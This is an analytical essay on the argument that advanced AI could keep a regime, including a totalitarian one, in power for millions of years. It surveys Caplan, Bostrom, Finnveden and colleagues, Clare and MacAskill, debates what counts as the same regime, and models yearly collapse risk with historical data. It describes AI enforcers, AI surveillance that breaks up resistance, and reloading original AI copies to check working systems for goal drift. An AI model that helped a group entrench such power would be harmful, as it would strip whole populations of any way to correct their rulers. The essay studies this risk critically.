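# The Argument That AI Could Make a Regime Stable for Millions of Years

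## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries, millennia or indefinitely. No such regime has existed. Over the past twenty years, a small group of writers, including the economist Bryan Caplan and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, have argued that technology could make one possible. The more recent writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could keep a government in power, and its aims unchanged, for millions of years.

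Totalitarian regimes have so far been short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and communist rule in Russia lasted 74, from 1917 to 1991. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years, since 1948. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Clare (2024) names three forces that brought such regimes down, alone or in combination. Outside enemies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge in war. Internal resistance from rival political groups or the public undermined others. The third force is succession, because a regime may soften or fall apart after its leader dies or steps down. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over.

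AI could help protect a regime from foreign rivals, internal resistance and the death of its dictator. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or intimidate them into submission. AI-run surveillance, lie detection and weapons could break up resistance before it became dangerous. An AI system instructed to keep control of a society could keep following those instructions long after the dictator died.

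### The main terms

A regime consists of the rulers, rules and goals by which a group holds and uses power over a society. Clare calls a regime totalitarian if it enforces the whole population's complete subservience to the state, whereas other autocracies only concentrate power. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that only a small fraction of their brutality served to keep them in power, and that the rest was meant to turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. The features of totalitarianism that Caplan lists, taken from the historian Richard Pipes, fit that aim: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and a centrally commanded economy.

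If Caplan is right about the motive, a ruler who only wanted to stay in power could drop much of this apparatus. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that a dictatorship able to design its citizens to be loyal would not need to watch them at all.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the fullest statement of the argument, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume AI at roughly the human level and leave out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, partly because human-level intelligence is easier to reason about and partly because the argument does not seem to need more. AI with the right stabilising characteristics might take longer to develop than AGI itself, so they do not assume that a regime could make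 itself permanent as soon as AGI arrives. They also think that AI that remained well below human level in some areas might be enough.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. AI enforcers are AI systems and robots that do the work of soldiers, police, informers and officials. A dominant institution has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to stay in power. Much of the argument depends on this last definition, which assumes that the institution has already won the struggle for supremacy.

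Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world (other writers define it by whether anyone could still change course). Much can still change after a lock-in in the first sense. MacAskill observes that if the United States or China became the one dominant power after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might keep changing a great deal, but which country became dominant could still shape everything afterwards.

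### How the argument developed

In October 2005 Caplan posted extracts from a chapter in progress on the economics site Econlib (2005). He asked whether the short duration of totalitarian regimes was "inherent or accidental". If totalitarianism by its nature ends early, the danger is limited. If the twentieth-century regimes fell through accidents, later ones could learn from their mistakes and rule indefinitely. Caplan took the second possibility seriously, and he feared any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government. World government worried him because free neighbours had demoralised the heirs of totalitarian rulers, and a world government would have no neighbours.

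The chapter appeared in 2008. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile lists better surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for leaders, but not AI, as the technologies that Caplan thought could prolong such a regime.

Bostrom, one of the two editors who had asked Caplan for the chapter, described a concept that later authors took up. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could be good or bad. A bad one would lack the checks that exist in a world of many states, where a badly run country may lose a war, lose people to emigration or have citizens who are inspired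 by a better-run country next door. Bostrom suggested that a singleton with sufficiently advanced surveillance, mind control and other security technologies "might be perpetually stable". He made this suggestion in one short paragraph, with little argument for it.

A detailed argument based on AI appeared only in the 2020s. Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, reviewed arguments for and against the technical feasibility of permanently fixed goals, assuming that stable, goal-directed AGI exists. *AGI and Lock-in*, with Lukas Finnveden as lead author, incorporated an unfinished report that Riedel had prepared at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Many of the paper's ideas came from Carl Shulman. Finnveden and colleagues posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022, though the web edition gives a release date in October 2023.

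Clare's profile returned to totalitarianism and divided the path to it into three steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Clare also considered a smaller disaster in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country, using technology that it may not have invented itself.

MacAskill's essay of August 2025 gives the most concrete picture of how AI might keep a regime stable. Suppose a single global power wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce that constitution and gives it the means to do so, either by letting it govern or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places. As working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have kept to their goals, which MacAskill compares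 to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. MacAskill does not think a global power is strictly necessary. Single countries could do the same within their own borders, and two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that the AI systems on both sides enforce.

The argument comes from a small circle of people. Bostrom edited Caplan; MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which published Clare; and Forethought published both MacAskill's essay and the web edition of *AGI and Lock-in*. On whether AI could technically hold a regime in place, 80,000 Hours refers readers to the report by Finnveden and colleagues, and MacAskill explicitly recaps it. The agreement among these authors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the later texts mostly rely on that one report for feasibility.

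### What *AGI and Lock-in* asserts

Finnveden and colleagues make three assertions, all of them conditional on AGI being available:

1. People will be able to preserve very detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future, with no loss of information.
2. Given enough investment, they will be able to develop AGI-based institutions that, with high probability, pursue any such values competently and faithfully until something external stops them, or until the values themselves imply that they should stop.
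3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution, and give it the power to defend itself against external threats, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

These claims are about feasibility. The three authors discuss only briefly how likely it is that anyone will build such an institution. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change. They also allow that most people might come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case the early choices would matter less.

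The third assertion is conditional on an agreement among most of the powerful, which is about as favourable a start as possible. A would-be dictator would have to reach the same position by conquest or by capturing a powerful government, and the three assertions don't imply that this can be done. Clare's first two steps, emergence and domination, address that part of the process. Once an institution is dominant, however, the argument for its survival no longer depends on how it got there, only on its power, the loyalty of its AI systems and its determination to stay in place.

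The assertions apply to good regimes as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could preserve goals such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or whatever some chosen group of humans would have wanted. They also argue that liberal democracy may need some stability of this kind to survive in the long run, since otherwise a worse system could one day take over and entrench itself. An institution might allow change only from a few approved sources, such as voting. If the same methods would preserve almost any set of goals, their existence gives no reason to expect a totalitarian regime in particular.

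The three authors call the arguments for storing goals and for resisting disruption solid, but the argument for lasting loyalty somewhat less certain, because they cannot identify and exclude every way in which an AI system's goals might drift. They are most confident about a span of millions of years on Earth. A regime could last that long by giving up economic growth and new technology, so that its AI systems seldom met a situation its founders had not foreseen. A forecast for billions or trillions of years would also have to account for space travel, possible alien civilisations and physical events that nobody can now predict.

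### The eight conditions

The argument depends on eight conditions. Several have a strong version, which makes for vivid scenarios, and a weaker version that would be enough to keep a regime stable for a million years.

1. The regime can store its goals without loss. This is necessary, since some record has to outlast every person and every machine that exists at the founding. Storing whole minds, such as digital emulations of human brains, would help with cases nobody foresaw, but a regime with simple goals could manage with less.
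2. Its AI systems stay loyal to those goals. The institution as a whole has to stay loyal. Individual systems can go astray as long as others notice and reset them.
3. AI enforcers replace the people on whom the ruler depends. For the essential jobs, above all in the army and the security forces, this is necessary: a million years is about 40,000 human generations, and any one of them might refuse to serve. Assigning an AI system to watch every person around the clock would make revolt harder still, though Finnveden and colleagues think it far more than stability requires.
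4. Succession ends. Final authority has to stop passing between mortal people who may disagree with their predecessors. A cure for ageing would be one way to arrange this, and a dispensable one, because an AI system could hold the authority instead.
5. The regime keeps rivals out. It must be able to hold off any foreign power or domestic movement strong enough to overthrow it. Ruling the whole world makes this much easier. Failing that, lasting defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it, might serve.
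6. The regime survives natural catastrophes. It needs copies of everything important in many places, and sources of energy that work when dust blots out the sun. Settlements in space are a bonus on this timescale and become a necessity only over a billion years or more, as the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.
7. Technological change does not upset the regime. Technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology remains to be invented, would remove this danger, but a regime need not reach it. It could halt research, or keep so large a lead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.
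8. Someone chooses to do it. Feasibility does not depend on this condition, but the outcome normally would. The choice need not come all at once, because rulers could use each period in power to secure a longer one, a process that MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that the world's values could even stabilise by default, without much deliberate effort.

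These eight conditions are linked, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds of meeting each one. Several depend on loyal AI systems, which let a ruler automate the army, leave authority to a successor that will not change course, and watch for rebels. If that loyalty fails, the third and fourth conditions probably fail too. But meeting one condition does not make up for failing another, and a regime with perfectly obedient robots could still lose a war to a stronger neighbour.

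Someone could also accept the first seven conditions and still think the outcome unlikely, because those conditions concern only what a determined and well-placed founder could achieve. The published estimates each combine a guess about what technology will allow with a guess about what people will do with it. They range from Clare's figure of under 1% for roughly the next century to the 5% for the next thousand years that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2008) from his chapter.

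## What would count as the same regime after a million years?

The claim that AI could keep a regime in power for a million years is true or false only once someone specifies what has to last that long. The same problem arises over mere decades in North Korea. The Kim family has ruled from the start, but the country adopted a new constitution in 1972, and in early 2024 Kim Jong Un gave up the aim of reunification with the South, for which his grandfather had gone to war. The regime is therefore 78 years old if it is defined by its ruling family, 54 if by its constitution, and less than three if by its policy towards the South.

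### Rulers, institutions, rules and goals

In *Politics*, Aristotle raised the problem through a dispute about debts. When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honour existing contracts because, they argued, the tyrant had made them, not the state. Settling the dispute requires knowing when a state is still the same state. Aristotle considered comparing a city to a river, which stays the same although its water is always flowing away, but he preferred to compare it to a chorus. The same singers can form a tragic chorus and then a comic one, and these are different choruses because the arrangement has changed. He concluded that a city is the same chiefly when its constitution is the same, even if all the inhabitants are different. By a constitution he meant the arrangement of offices, above all the highest, not a document.

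He left open whether a new government has to pay the tyrant's debts. Under international law it now mostly does, because a state survives a change of government, even a revolution. Russia kept the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council after 1991 and took on its foreign debts, although communist rule had ended. This legal continuity helps to decide who owes money, but not whether a tyranny has lasted, because a state can keep it however many of its tyrants fall.

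Whether a regime counts as the same after a million years could depend on whether its rulers, its institutions, its rules or its goals have persisted. Any one of these can survive while the other three change.

A dictator who never aged could convert to a new religion after three centuries, dissolve the party that had brought him to power, rewrite the laws and pursue aims he had once imprisoned people for. Almost nothing but the ruler would be the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how people today might improve the far future, suggests that society under a permanent dictator could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. So even if we knew that the same person would still rule in a million years, we would know little about how anyone would live.

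Institutions can outlast their goals as well as their members. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 under several leaders and four constitutions, and it went from abolishing private business to admitting business owners as members. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objected to MacAskill that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly.

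Rules can also stay fixed while everything under them changes. If a country kept one electoral law for a million years, each election could still bring in new rulers, who might abolish the ministries and reverse the last government's aims. Many constitutions also contain rules for their own amendment. Harvard Gazette's *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that the whole purpose of the American Constitution is to stop a future society from doing whatever it wants. The article rejects this view, arguing that the founders wanted both to prevent change and to allow it without violence. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving it power to interfere with slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the states instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished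 slavery. If keeping its amending procedure is enough to make a regime the same, it can remain the same regime while lawfully reversing nearly everything its founders set it up to protect.

Finally, a regime's goals can persist even after everything else about it has been replaced. Suppose a junta founds a state to keep one religion supreme. A council of clerics takes over from the junta, and AI systems then take over from the council. Each new ruler replaces the laws, courts and army with ones that serve the goal better. None of the original officials or laws remain, but the same faith is still supreme and the same heresies are still forbidden.

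This last case resembles the ship of Theseus, which, according to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved by replacing each plank as it rotted. Philosophers still disagree about whether a ship with none of its original planks is the same ship. A regime defined by its goals can have every part replaced and remain the same regime. But its goals might also change gradually. Each generation could want almost exactly what the previous one wanted, and the last could still want the opposite of the first. Deciding whether the regime is the same therefore requires comparing its current goals with the founders' goals, not with those of a century ago.

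Thomas Hobbes added a second ship to the Ship of Theseus puzzle, built from the discarded planks. In MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, the working systems would be like the repaired ship, and the original system kept to check them would be like the ship built from old planks. If the two disagreed, the working systems would control the army even though the original had the founding goals.

### Three accounts of lock-in

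Writers on lock-in have mostly asked instead when the future stops being open. In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts the catastrophes that would destroy humanity's potential by which aspects of the future get locked in. The result could be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. For Ord, lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. In a 2019 talk, he described a totalitarian "world in chains" as having only a narrow range of terrible futures left and "no way out".

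Finnveden and colleagues quote Ord's definition but don't use it. Whether something can change depends on who might change it and what options they have, which is hard to specify for beings designed to dislike certain changes. Finnveden and colleagues rely instead on a drop in uncertainty about the long run.

Defining stability by probability requires choosing whose uncertainty to use. If we used our own, the world could become locked in merely because someone learned more history. Finnveden and colleagues instead imagine a hyper-informed observer who has seen the course of millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of people not yet born as random. They call an institution very stable if this observer would give it a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. People who know less can be unsure what the observer would conclude, and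 might say that an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable.

Finnveden and colleagues also define a narrower event, global value lock-in. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set. The lock-in need not be permanent, and they would include a case that lasted a billion years and ended on contact with aliens.

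In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they predictably change how good the future is likely to be. On this view, lock-in is a large amount of path-dependence, with no clear point where it begins. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime, and he includes values that specify how they should be revised.

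*Beyond Existential Risk* returns to a stricter definition, in which civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Civilisation also meets this definition if it enters the state's basin of attraction, the range of conditions from which it would drift into that state.

### Where the accounts disagree

If a dictator could change course at any time but never does, whether that world meets Ord's definition depends on whose powers count. The subjects have no way out, but the dictator could free them with a single order. Ord surely means to include such a world. His book also counts as a dystopia a world that its misguided inhabitants want to keep, so it would be unfair to read "impossible" literally.

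Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem because their observer only has to predict what the dictator will do. Stability then depends on that prediction rather than on how long the regime actually lasted. If a dictator seriously considered abdicating every century, and by luck always decided against it, the regime would have lasted without ever being very stable. MacAskill counts rulers who could change things but won't among the central cases. He would also count a dictator's rise to global power as persistently path-dependent even if the dictator might later step down or reconsider, because that rise makes permanent rule more likely.

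Suppose a regime alternates forever between terror and relaxation. Ord's definition covers it if nobody can break the cycle. Under the definition of Finnveden and colleagues, the answer depends on which feature of the regime is in question. The observer can predict that the alternation will continue, but can tell whether year one million will be a year of terror only if the timing is regular, for example if each phase lasts exactly fifty years. MacAskill mentions boom-and-bust cycles as a case that too strict a definition of a persisting state would leave out. The definition in *Beyond Existential Risk* includes them only if a whole cycle can count as one state.

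Whether a regime that cycles counts as the same regime depends partly on why it cycles. A government that loosens its control every fifty years because doing so keeps it in power has the same goals throughout. If two hostile parties alternate in power, neither party's goals stay in force, and the only lasting regime is whatever forces each to hand power to the other.

The United States is an example of a fixed text whose application changed. No amendment altered its Constitution between 1804 and 1865. Yet the legal historian Alison LaCroix argues in *Dispatches From Amendment Valley* that the Constitution changed profoundly between 1815 and 1861, especially on the nature of the Union, and that this happened through debate rather than changes to the text. The document was close to impossible to change in those years, but what people did in its name was not. The definition based on uncertainty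 gives the same split result. Finnveden and colleagues use the Bible to explain why a text settles so little. Its authors recorded too few details of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. An AI system with only a text to go on would have the same problem.

MacAskill has the loosest standard of these writers. He thinks the American founders may already have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, in "modified but recognisable form". That would happen if the United States won the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then preserved those liberal values.

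### Choosing a criterion

On so generous a standard, permanence is fairly easy to reach. Compare three predictions about a regime founded this century. The strictest is that in a million years a power will still be enforcing the founders' goals. A looser one is that some recognisable descendant of the regime will be in power, and the loosest is that the founding will have left some lasting mark. Whatever makes the first true makes the second true, and whatever makes the second true makes the third true, so the probabilities can only rise:

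P(same goals enforced) ≤ P(recognisable descendant) ≤ P(lasting mark).

A looser definition of "the same regime" makes it more likely that a regime will last a million years, but also makes that prospect less alarming. Much of Europe lives under laws that descend from Napoleon's civil code, and nobody concludes that Napoleon still rules. A million years of the Khmer Rouge's programme would be a catastrophe, but a world that still bore some mark of the Khmer Rouge might be a pleasant place to live. MacAskill's claim that events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have persistently path-dependent effects is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a tyranny will last. Support for this looser prediction does not by itself justify warnings about the horrors of a lasting tyranny.

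A criterion can also be too strict. If it required every ruler, office and statute to survive, no regime would meet it, and the claim about AI would be false for an uninteresting reason.

The danger Caplan and Clare describe comes from what a regime does to people, which depends mainly on its goals and its power to achieve them. A regime therefore remains the same regime as long as some power holds its founding goals and can enforce them. Rulers, institutions and rules matter only so far as they keep those goals in force or are part of them.

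The goals must be specific enough to exclude most of what other powerful groups would do. A goal such as "obey whoever is in charge" is too broad, because it would survive any coup. This criterion also does not measure how bad a regime is. A government whose citizens were designed to be loyal could keep its goals but stop being totalitarian. Finnveden and colleagues admit a related weakness in their own definition, which does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current views from the settled opinion of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument.

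To last, a regime must be able to enforce its goals as well as keep them. A government in exile, or an unaltered copy of the founding AI, may keep its goals forever, but the regime ends when it can no longer impose them, even if somebody restores it to power a century later.

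## How small would the yearly risk of collapse have to be?

A regime that lasts a million years has to get through a million separate years, and even a very small chance of collapse in each of them adds up. The annual failure rate, written h, is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year ends during that year. By the criterion chosen above, a regime ends when no power both holds its founding goals and can enforce them. If h is the same every year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, the chance of surviving two is (1 − h)², and the chance of surviving T years is

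S(T) = (1 − h)^T ≈ e^(−hT).

The approximation holds when h is small. Under this model, doubling the period squares the chance of survival. Toby Ord applies the same model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Likewise, a regime with a 50% chance of lasting a century has a 25% chance of lasting two, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting ten.

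Turning the formula round gives the failure rate that a regime can afford, h ≈ −ln(S)/T.

| Chance of lasting the whole period | Highest yearly rate for 1,000 years | Highest yearly rate for 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 90% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

A regime with a 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse each year would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and would last 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as states have existed. But its chance of lasting a million years would be e^(−100), less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. A tyranny could oppress hundreds of generations and still have practically no chance of lasting as long as the spans that Finnveden and colleagues discuss.

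The rates in the table are totals for all causes of collapse together. When risks are small, the rates for separate causes simply add up, so if five causes contributed equally, each would have to stay below about 1 in 7 million a year for even odds. (Natural catastrophes alone could use up the whole allowance if an AI-run regime were no hardier than humanity is now.)

### How long regimes have lasted

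In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE roughly followed an exponential distribution, with a mean of about 220 years. A constant risk of collapse produces this pattern. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, analyzed 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is about 0.69 times the mean, so the fit is close. A formal test showed no significant departure from the exponential, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had taken the mean from the same data.

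Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues reached a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then stayed high but steady. The pattern appeared in both of their databases: MOROS, with 324 states between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and Seshat, with 291 polities (both described in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University pointed out when it announced the results.

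Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires include Elam, in what is now Iran, which lasted around 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice, which lasted just over 1,000. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) excludes 30 polities, including these two, because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not qualify as states. Leaving out very long-lived polities makes the risk of collapse at old ages look higher. The databases also differ in where they end one polity and begin another. Ciliberti's source counts Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a new one. Kemp's entries can end with anything from a full social collapse to Rome's change from republic to empire.

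For a regime meant to be permanent, it matters little which study is right, because neither found that states become safer as they age. *Cliophysics*, a 2010 paper that applied engineers' reliability theory to African polities, however, reports a U-shaped failure rate in some countries, which falls from a high start, stays flat for a time, then rises again as the government loses legitimacy.

The oldest states also did not necessarily keep their founders' goals. According to the University of Exeter, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer than usual, but only by reinventing themselves. A database records such a society as surviving throughout, even if the reinvention replaced its goals. The opposite error occurs when one general overthrows another and pursues the same aims, but the database records an ending.

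Modern autocracies don't last as long as empires. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Their data cover 280 regimes over 4,587 country-years. Each regime can end only once, so the average failure rate was at most 280/4,587, or 6.1% a year. The true figure is lower because some of the regimes were still in power in 2010.

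Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover more than 1,900 regimes of every type from 1789 to 2016. They define a regime by the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, and they count small changes that others ignore. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues count 487. A stricter definition can thus roughly double the failure rate, but this difference is small compared with the gap between any historical rate and the rate needed for a regime to last a million years.

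| Sample | Source | Yearly failure rate | Times too high for even odds over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 empires | Ciliberti | 0.34% | 4,800 |
| 41 ancient empires | Arbesman | 0.45% | 6,600 |
| Regimes of all types, 1880 to the First World War | Djuve and colleagues | 1–5% | 14,000–72,000 |
| Autocracies, 1946–2010 | Geddes and colleagues | at most 6.1% | at most 88,000 |

Individual rulers last even less time. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years. An emperor had an even chance of reigning for another ten years, however long he had already reigned.

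The risk in some years was also far higher than these averages. About 20% of the regimes in the data of Djuve and colleagues broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and almost as large a share did so in the years directly after each world war. Breakdowns have been relatively rare since 1995, but a few calm decades are little evidence of how a regime would fare in the next crisis. Suppose a regime were in danger only during one crisis year each century. It would face 10,000 crises in a million years, and to have at least an even chance of surviving them all, its chance of falling in each would have to be below about 1 in 14,000.

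### Why these rates may not carry over

Every regime in these samples depended on people who aged, died and could refuse orders, and nearly all had rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is therefore only weak evidence about a regime that had removed these sources of change. MacAskill compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot, and someone who had watched only the spin, even for a long time, would have a false idea of what happens afterwards.

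This is a fair objection to using the historical rates as forecasts, but they still help measure how much AI would have to reduce the risk. If AI removed 99.9% of the risk from a yearly rate of 6.1%, the remaining rate would be about 1 in 16,000, still nearly 90 times too high for even odds. The argument therefore works only if AI brings every serious cause of collapse close to zero, rather than just making coups or revolts much rarer. A single cause that stayed at 1 in 10,000 a year would be enough to make the argument fail.

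No one could confirm such a low rate just by watching regimes. By a standard statistical rule, if no failure occurs in n trials, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the yearly rate was below 1 in 1.4 million, observers would need more than 4 million regime-years without a collapse, for example by watching 200 such regimes for over 21,000 years. Confidence in the rate would have to come from understanding how the regime works and testing its parts.

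### Lock-in escape velocity

The discussion so far has assumed a constant failure rate. But a government could lower that rate over time by strengthening its position, so it would not need to be safe for a million years at the outset. MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity is a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make a further 20 very likely, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Finnveden and colleagues had earlier described a similar process, in which a dominant power at first secures only a few decades of stability and leaves most of the expense, and even the choice of what to make permanent, until later.

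If the terms last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, n terms cover 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Sixteen terms cover 655,350 years and seventeen cover 1,310,710, so the regime would reach a million years during its seventeenth term. If it has a 96% chance of completing each term, its chance of completing all seventeen is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%.

A 4% risk over the first ten years is about 1 in 245 a year, which lies between Arbesman's and Ciliberti's average rates for empires. A regime could therefore start with the ordinary risk of a historical empire and still have even odds of lasting a million years, if its yearly risk halved with every term. By the seventeenth term, the rate would be about 1 in 16 million. This is why MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. The early years would be by far the most dangerous, since the first five terms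 cover only 310 years but carry as much risk as the last five, which cover more than 1.2 million.

The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the regime has a 96% chance of completing its first term. At the highest collapse rate compatible with the data of Geddes and colleagues, an autocracy would have only a 53% chance of lasting ten years. The second is that the regime never stops improving. If it keeps to the schedule for ten terms, about 10,000 years, and then finds no further way to make itself safer, its yearly risk of collapse stays at about 1 in 125,000, and its chance of reaching a million years falls from 50% to about 1 in 4,000.

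Even a schedule of steady 96% terms does not lead to permanence. Every doubling of the regime's age costs it another 4%, so its chance of survival keeps falling, to about 33% at a billion years and 22% at a trillion. For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, the sum of its yearly risks over all future time must be finite:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … < ∞.

For the regime to have a chance of never collapsing, its yearly risk must fall fast enough that the risks over all future years add up to a finite total. If the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the regime's age, the total grows without limit and collapse is eventually certain. A risk that falls in proportion to 1/t² has a finite total. In the example, this means the risk per term has to shrink as well as the risk per year. If the regime had a 4% chance of failing in the first term, 2% in the second, 1% in the third and so on,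 halving each term, the risks would add up to 8%, and it would have about a 92% chance of never failing.

A million years is a less demanding target. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risks of collapse can add up to no more than about 0.69, or 0.105 for a 90% chance. These limits are the same however the risk is distributed over time.

### Uncertainty about the rate

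Nobody knows the failure rate of a kind of regime that has never existed, and this uncertainty affects the answer more than any detail of the schedule. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that an AI-run regime would fail at a rate of 1% a year, and 10% likely that the rate would be 1 in 100 million. The average of the two rates, weighted by these probabilities, is about 0.9% a year. Putting that average into the survival formula gives a chance of practically zero, but this is the wrong calculation. The right one averages the chances of survival:

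P(lasts T years) = p₁e^(−h₁T) + p₂e^(−h₂T) + …

Consider a 90% probability that the yearly risk of collapse is 1%, and a 10% probability that it is 1 in 100 million. At the higher risk, the regime would almost certainly collapse within a thousand years, while at the lower risk it would have a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Its overall chance of lasting a million years is therefore about 9.9%, almost the same as the 10% probability given to the lower risk.

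Reducing the yearly risk of collapse further, to 1 in 10 billion, would raise the overall chance of a million-year regime only from 9.9% to 10%. Raising the credence that the proposed methods would work from 10% to 20% would double it. Someone who puts the overall chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% therefore mostly disagree about whether the methods would work at all. Finnveden and colleagues define stability in a way that keeps this doubt separate from an institution's own risk of failure.

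The argument for permanence has to give positive reasons for believing that a very low yearly risk of collapse is achievable. Ignorance about the risk is not enough to determine how likely the regime is to last. One way to express complete uncertainty is to treat each factor-of-ten range of risk as equally likely. If the possible risks run from 1 in 10 a year down to 1 in a billion, the regime then has a 34% chance of lasting a million years. If they stop at 1 in 10 million, the chance is 13%. The difference comes entirely from the choice of the lowest risk to include.

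A regime's survival would be evidence that its yearly risk of collapse was low. In the example with 90% and 10% credences, a regime with the high rate has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. If the regime did last that long, the credence that its rate was tiny should rise from 10% to about 94%, even though the regime had become no safer. This is one way the Lindy effect can arise, in which the expected future life of something grows in proportion to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technologies might remain detectable, recommends the effect as a guide when little is known about lifespans.

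Ciliberti found that the risk of collapse for premodern states stayed constant with age, and Scheffer and colleagues found that it rose and then levelled off. If some states had been fragile and others nearly permanent, the fragile ones would have collapsed early and the risk among the survivors would have fallen with age. The samples therefore show no evidence of a nearly permanent group, and the case for a tiny yearly risk has to rest on what AI would change.

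### Failures that strike every copy at once

Copying is the simplest way to reach a tiny failure rate. Suppose a regime keeps a full copy of everything it needs at each of ten sites, each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the regime replaces lost sites at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. The chance of this happening at least once in a million years is about 1 in 100 trillion.

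The calculation depends on independence. Engineers call an event that disables several backups together a common-cause failure, and adding more backups of the same kind does nothing to prevent it. If c is the yearly chance of such an event and p the chance of losing any one of n sites, the total risk is approximately

h ≈ c + pⁿ.

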